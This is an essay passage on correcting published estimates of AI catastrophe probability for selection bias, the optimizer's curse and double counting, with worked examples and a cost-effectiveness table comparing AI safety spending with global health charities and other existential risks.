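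Unequal errors can also lead to the wrong choice. In titotal's simulation of 15 well-studied and 15 speculative charities, the speculative ones were no better on average, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93 percent of the time, but it usually wasn't the best charity. Always picking the well-studied charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that something similar happens when people compare AI safety research with cash transfers to poor households, because the value of the research is far less certain. Coverage Critic says the bias also affects people who compare causes without a model.

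Catastrophe probabilities vary by orders of magnitude, so the formula makes more sense on a logarithmic scale. Suppose someone estimates the probability of AI catastrophe at 10 percent, and that the true probabilities of the dangers on a list of candidates are typically 0.1 percent, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If the estimate's errors also have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, α is 0.5, and the corrected probability is 1 percent, halfway between 10 and 0.1 percent on the logarithmic scale. If the errors have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the corrected probability is 4 percent, and if they have one of two orders, it is 0.25 percent.

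These corrections are far larger than any that response bias would justify, but they depend on assumptions that nobody can check. If the typical candidate danger had a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the 1 percent would become 0.03 percent. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and that the blogger did the same in a related paper a year later. This method estimates the prior from the options themselves, which works well when there are many options with measurable results, but there is no record of human extinctions from which to learn how much such dangers differ.

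One simulation of this kind ranked 100 imaginary threats by estimated probability, with two thirds of the estimates within a factor of 100 of the true value. In the median run, the top-ranked threat looked about 60,000 times more probable than it was. But this result depends heavily on how the simulation drew the true probabilities. In about nine runs out of ten, none of the 100 threats had a true probability above 1 in 10,000, so an estimate of 10 percent was almost certain to be wrong. People who think AI could be that dangerous would reject the assumption that true probabilities are so low, and the simulation provides no independent evidence for it.

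Another objection to the simulation is that chance should produce a different top threat each time, whereas several groups have put AI near the top. Their agreement is good evidence only if they judged independently. Defenders of the simulation say that later researchers had read the earlier ones' work. Critics reply that people from separate intellectual traditions became worried about AI, some before anyone had published a ranking.

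Instead of correcting the estimates, a commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* would use "cluster thinking", which means ranking causes by several separate lines of evidence and letting none of them dominate. This limits the damage from one badly wrong probability, but a cause whose importance really does rest on one large number will then rank too low.

### Correcting twice, or in only one direction

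Published estimates differ in what their authors have already corrected for. Suppose a researcher concludes from the arguments alone that the probability is 30 percent, but publishes 15 to allow for being surrounded by worried people. A reader who halves the 15 because safety researchers are a selected group has corrected for selection twice and ends at 7.5. The 80,000 Hours employee's 5 percent already includes a discount of this kind. Sceptics who have moved towards the specialists' estimates out of respect for their knowledge have also already adjusted their figures.

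It is also easy to double count when combining methods. Someone who adds superforecasters to a pool to balance the safety researchers, and then halves the safety researchers' figure, has corrected twice for the same problem. The optimizer's curse also overlaps with selection. A person who compares several dangers and goes to work on the one they think most probable is more likely to have overestimated that danger than the others. Correcting for the curse and then for entry into the field would partly remove the same error twice.

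titotal gives a parallel from charity evaluation. GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming children by 0.13, because the evidence depends heavily on one experiment whose results may not repeat. titotal thinks it would be a mistake to add a full correction for the optimizer's curse, because lucky trial results are one of the things that cause it. To avoid such errors with catastrophe probabilities, an estimator needs to know whether a person's number expresses their own reading of the arguments or already takes other people's opinions into account. Few surveys ask.

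Correcting only for biases that raise the reported figures is a mistake, because other biases may lower them. Some worried people refuse to build AI and so never become conference authors, and some specialists may understate their fears in public. Suppose that upward selection bias doubles the reported odds, while these two effects together divide them by 1.5. Correcting a reported 10 percent for the upward bias alone gives 5.3 percent, and correcting for all three effects gives 7.7 percent.

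In 2017, 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe, perhaps existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1 to 10 percent. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that this was too low and left out the view of most of the field. Citing private correspondence with researchers, the commenter said that more than 80 percent of specialists put the probability above 10 percent. Bensinger's 2021 survey later found that 58 percent of respondents did. The 80,000 Hours range may have reflected a deliberate discount, in which case the disagreement was about how large the discount should be.

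The same comment, in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, criticises publishing only a lower bound. One example was a statement that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, had "at least" a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. A lower bound is enough to justify working on a problem, but readers remember the number and forget the "at least". If they then discount it for selection, they reduce a figure that was already below the author's real estimate.

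### How published scale estimates treat selection

80,000 Hours has moved away from expert opinion as a basis for its case. Its 2022 profile of AI risk, written by Benjamin Hilton, opened with the argument that many AI experts see a non-negligible chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, announced its replacement. The new profile, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, gives the problem the highest priority and organises the case around five claims:

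- humans will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals
- such systems may be inclined to seek power over humanity
- they could succeed
- people might build them without enough safeguards
- too few people work on the problem

None of these claims is about what experts believe, so response bias in surveys does not affect them directly. The profile does mention the 2023 statement on extinction, but a list of signatories contains no probability to adjust. Selection could still affect the second and third claims if the arguments for them have received more attention than the arguments against.

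The philosopher Toby Ord gave the most quoted scale estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the total risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI that does not share human values at one in ten. He got the AI figure by combining a roughly even chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within the century with a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if it does. The even chance reflects the general view among AI experts, but the one in five is his own judgment, so a response-bias correction to AI Impacts' extinction question would leave his estimate unchanged. Selection could affect it through his choice of subject and colleagues, and the optimizer's curse is also relevant because he ranked AI first among many dangers.

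Carlsmith's estimate likewise comes from his own judgment of each step. So the leading scale estimates mostly don't use the survey figures whose response bias is disputed, and they don't formally correct for selection. They don't seem to formally correct for the optimizer's curse either. titotal found barely any discussion of it by organisations other than GiveWell, and none in the model Rethink Priorities uses to compare causes. GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for it, arguing that close scrutiny of its leading charities already reduces the problem.

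### When an adjustment changes a priority

Decisions about where to spend money or effort usually depend on a problem's scale, its tractability (how much additional work would reduce it), and how many people already work on it. These factors multiply, so they are convenient to compare in orders of magnitude. Halving a probability lowers the scale by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude, while reducing the probability from 10 to 0.1 percent lowers the scale by 2 orders of magnitude.

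Tractability is usually much less certain than that. Hilton's profile said that assessments of the tractability of making AI safe vary enormously. *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots* criticizes most analyses for assuming that ways exist to cut the risk by at least 1 percent, often by much more, and that people are competent to use them. Its author thinks even a 10 percent chance of some of the required steps is optimistic, because every major government and technology company would have to accept any solution.

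A hypothetical calculation shows how the two uncertainties compare. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, spending $1 billion would remove some fraction of the risk, and a good global health charity saves a life for $5,000. If the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent and the spending removes 1 percent of that risk, it saves 0.1 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each.

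| Probability of AI catastrophe | Cost per expected life if $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | Cost per expected life if it removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $125 | $12,500 |
| 5% | $250 | $25,000 |
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $1.25 million |

In this table, halving the probability never changes whether AI safety is more cost-effective than the charity. Lowering the probability to 0.1 percent changes it if the money removes 1 percent of the risk. A hundredfold error about tractability also changes it, even at a probability of 10 percent. A factor of two would matter only if the costs were already close, for example if AI safety saved a life for $4,000.

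Someone who counts future generations may multiply the lives at stake by a thousand or more, which would put AI safety ahead of the charity everywhere in the table. They have less reason to worry about even a hundredfold discount when comparing AI with global health. The discount matters again when they compare AI with another danger to the same future generations, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

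To compare dangers, an estimator has to correct the estimates for all of them in the same way. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at about 10 percent from AI and 0.1 percent from nuclear war, a ratio of about 100. Replacing only the AI figure with 0.1 percent would make the two risks equal, but specialists in nuclear war are also a selected group. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent from AI and 0.074 percent from nuclear war. Using their estimates for both dangers reduces the ratio to about 5.
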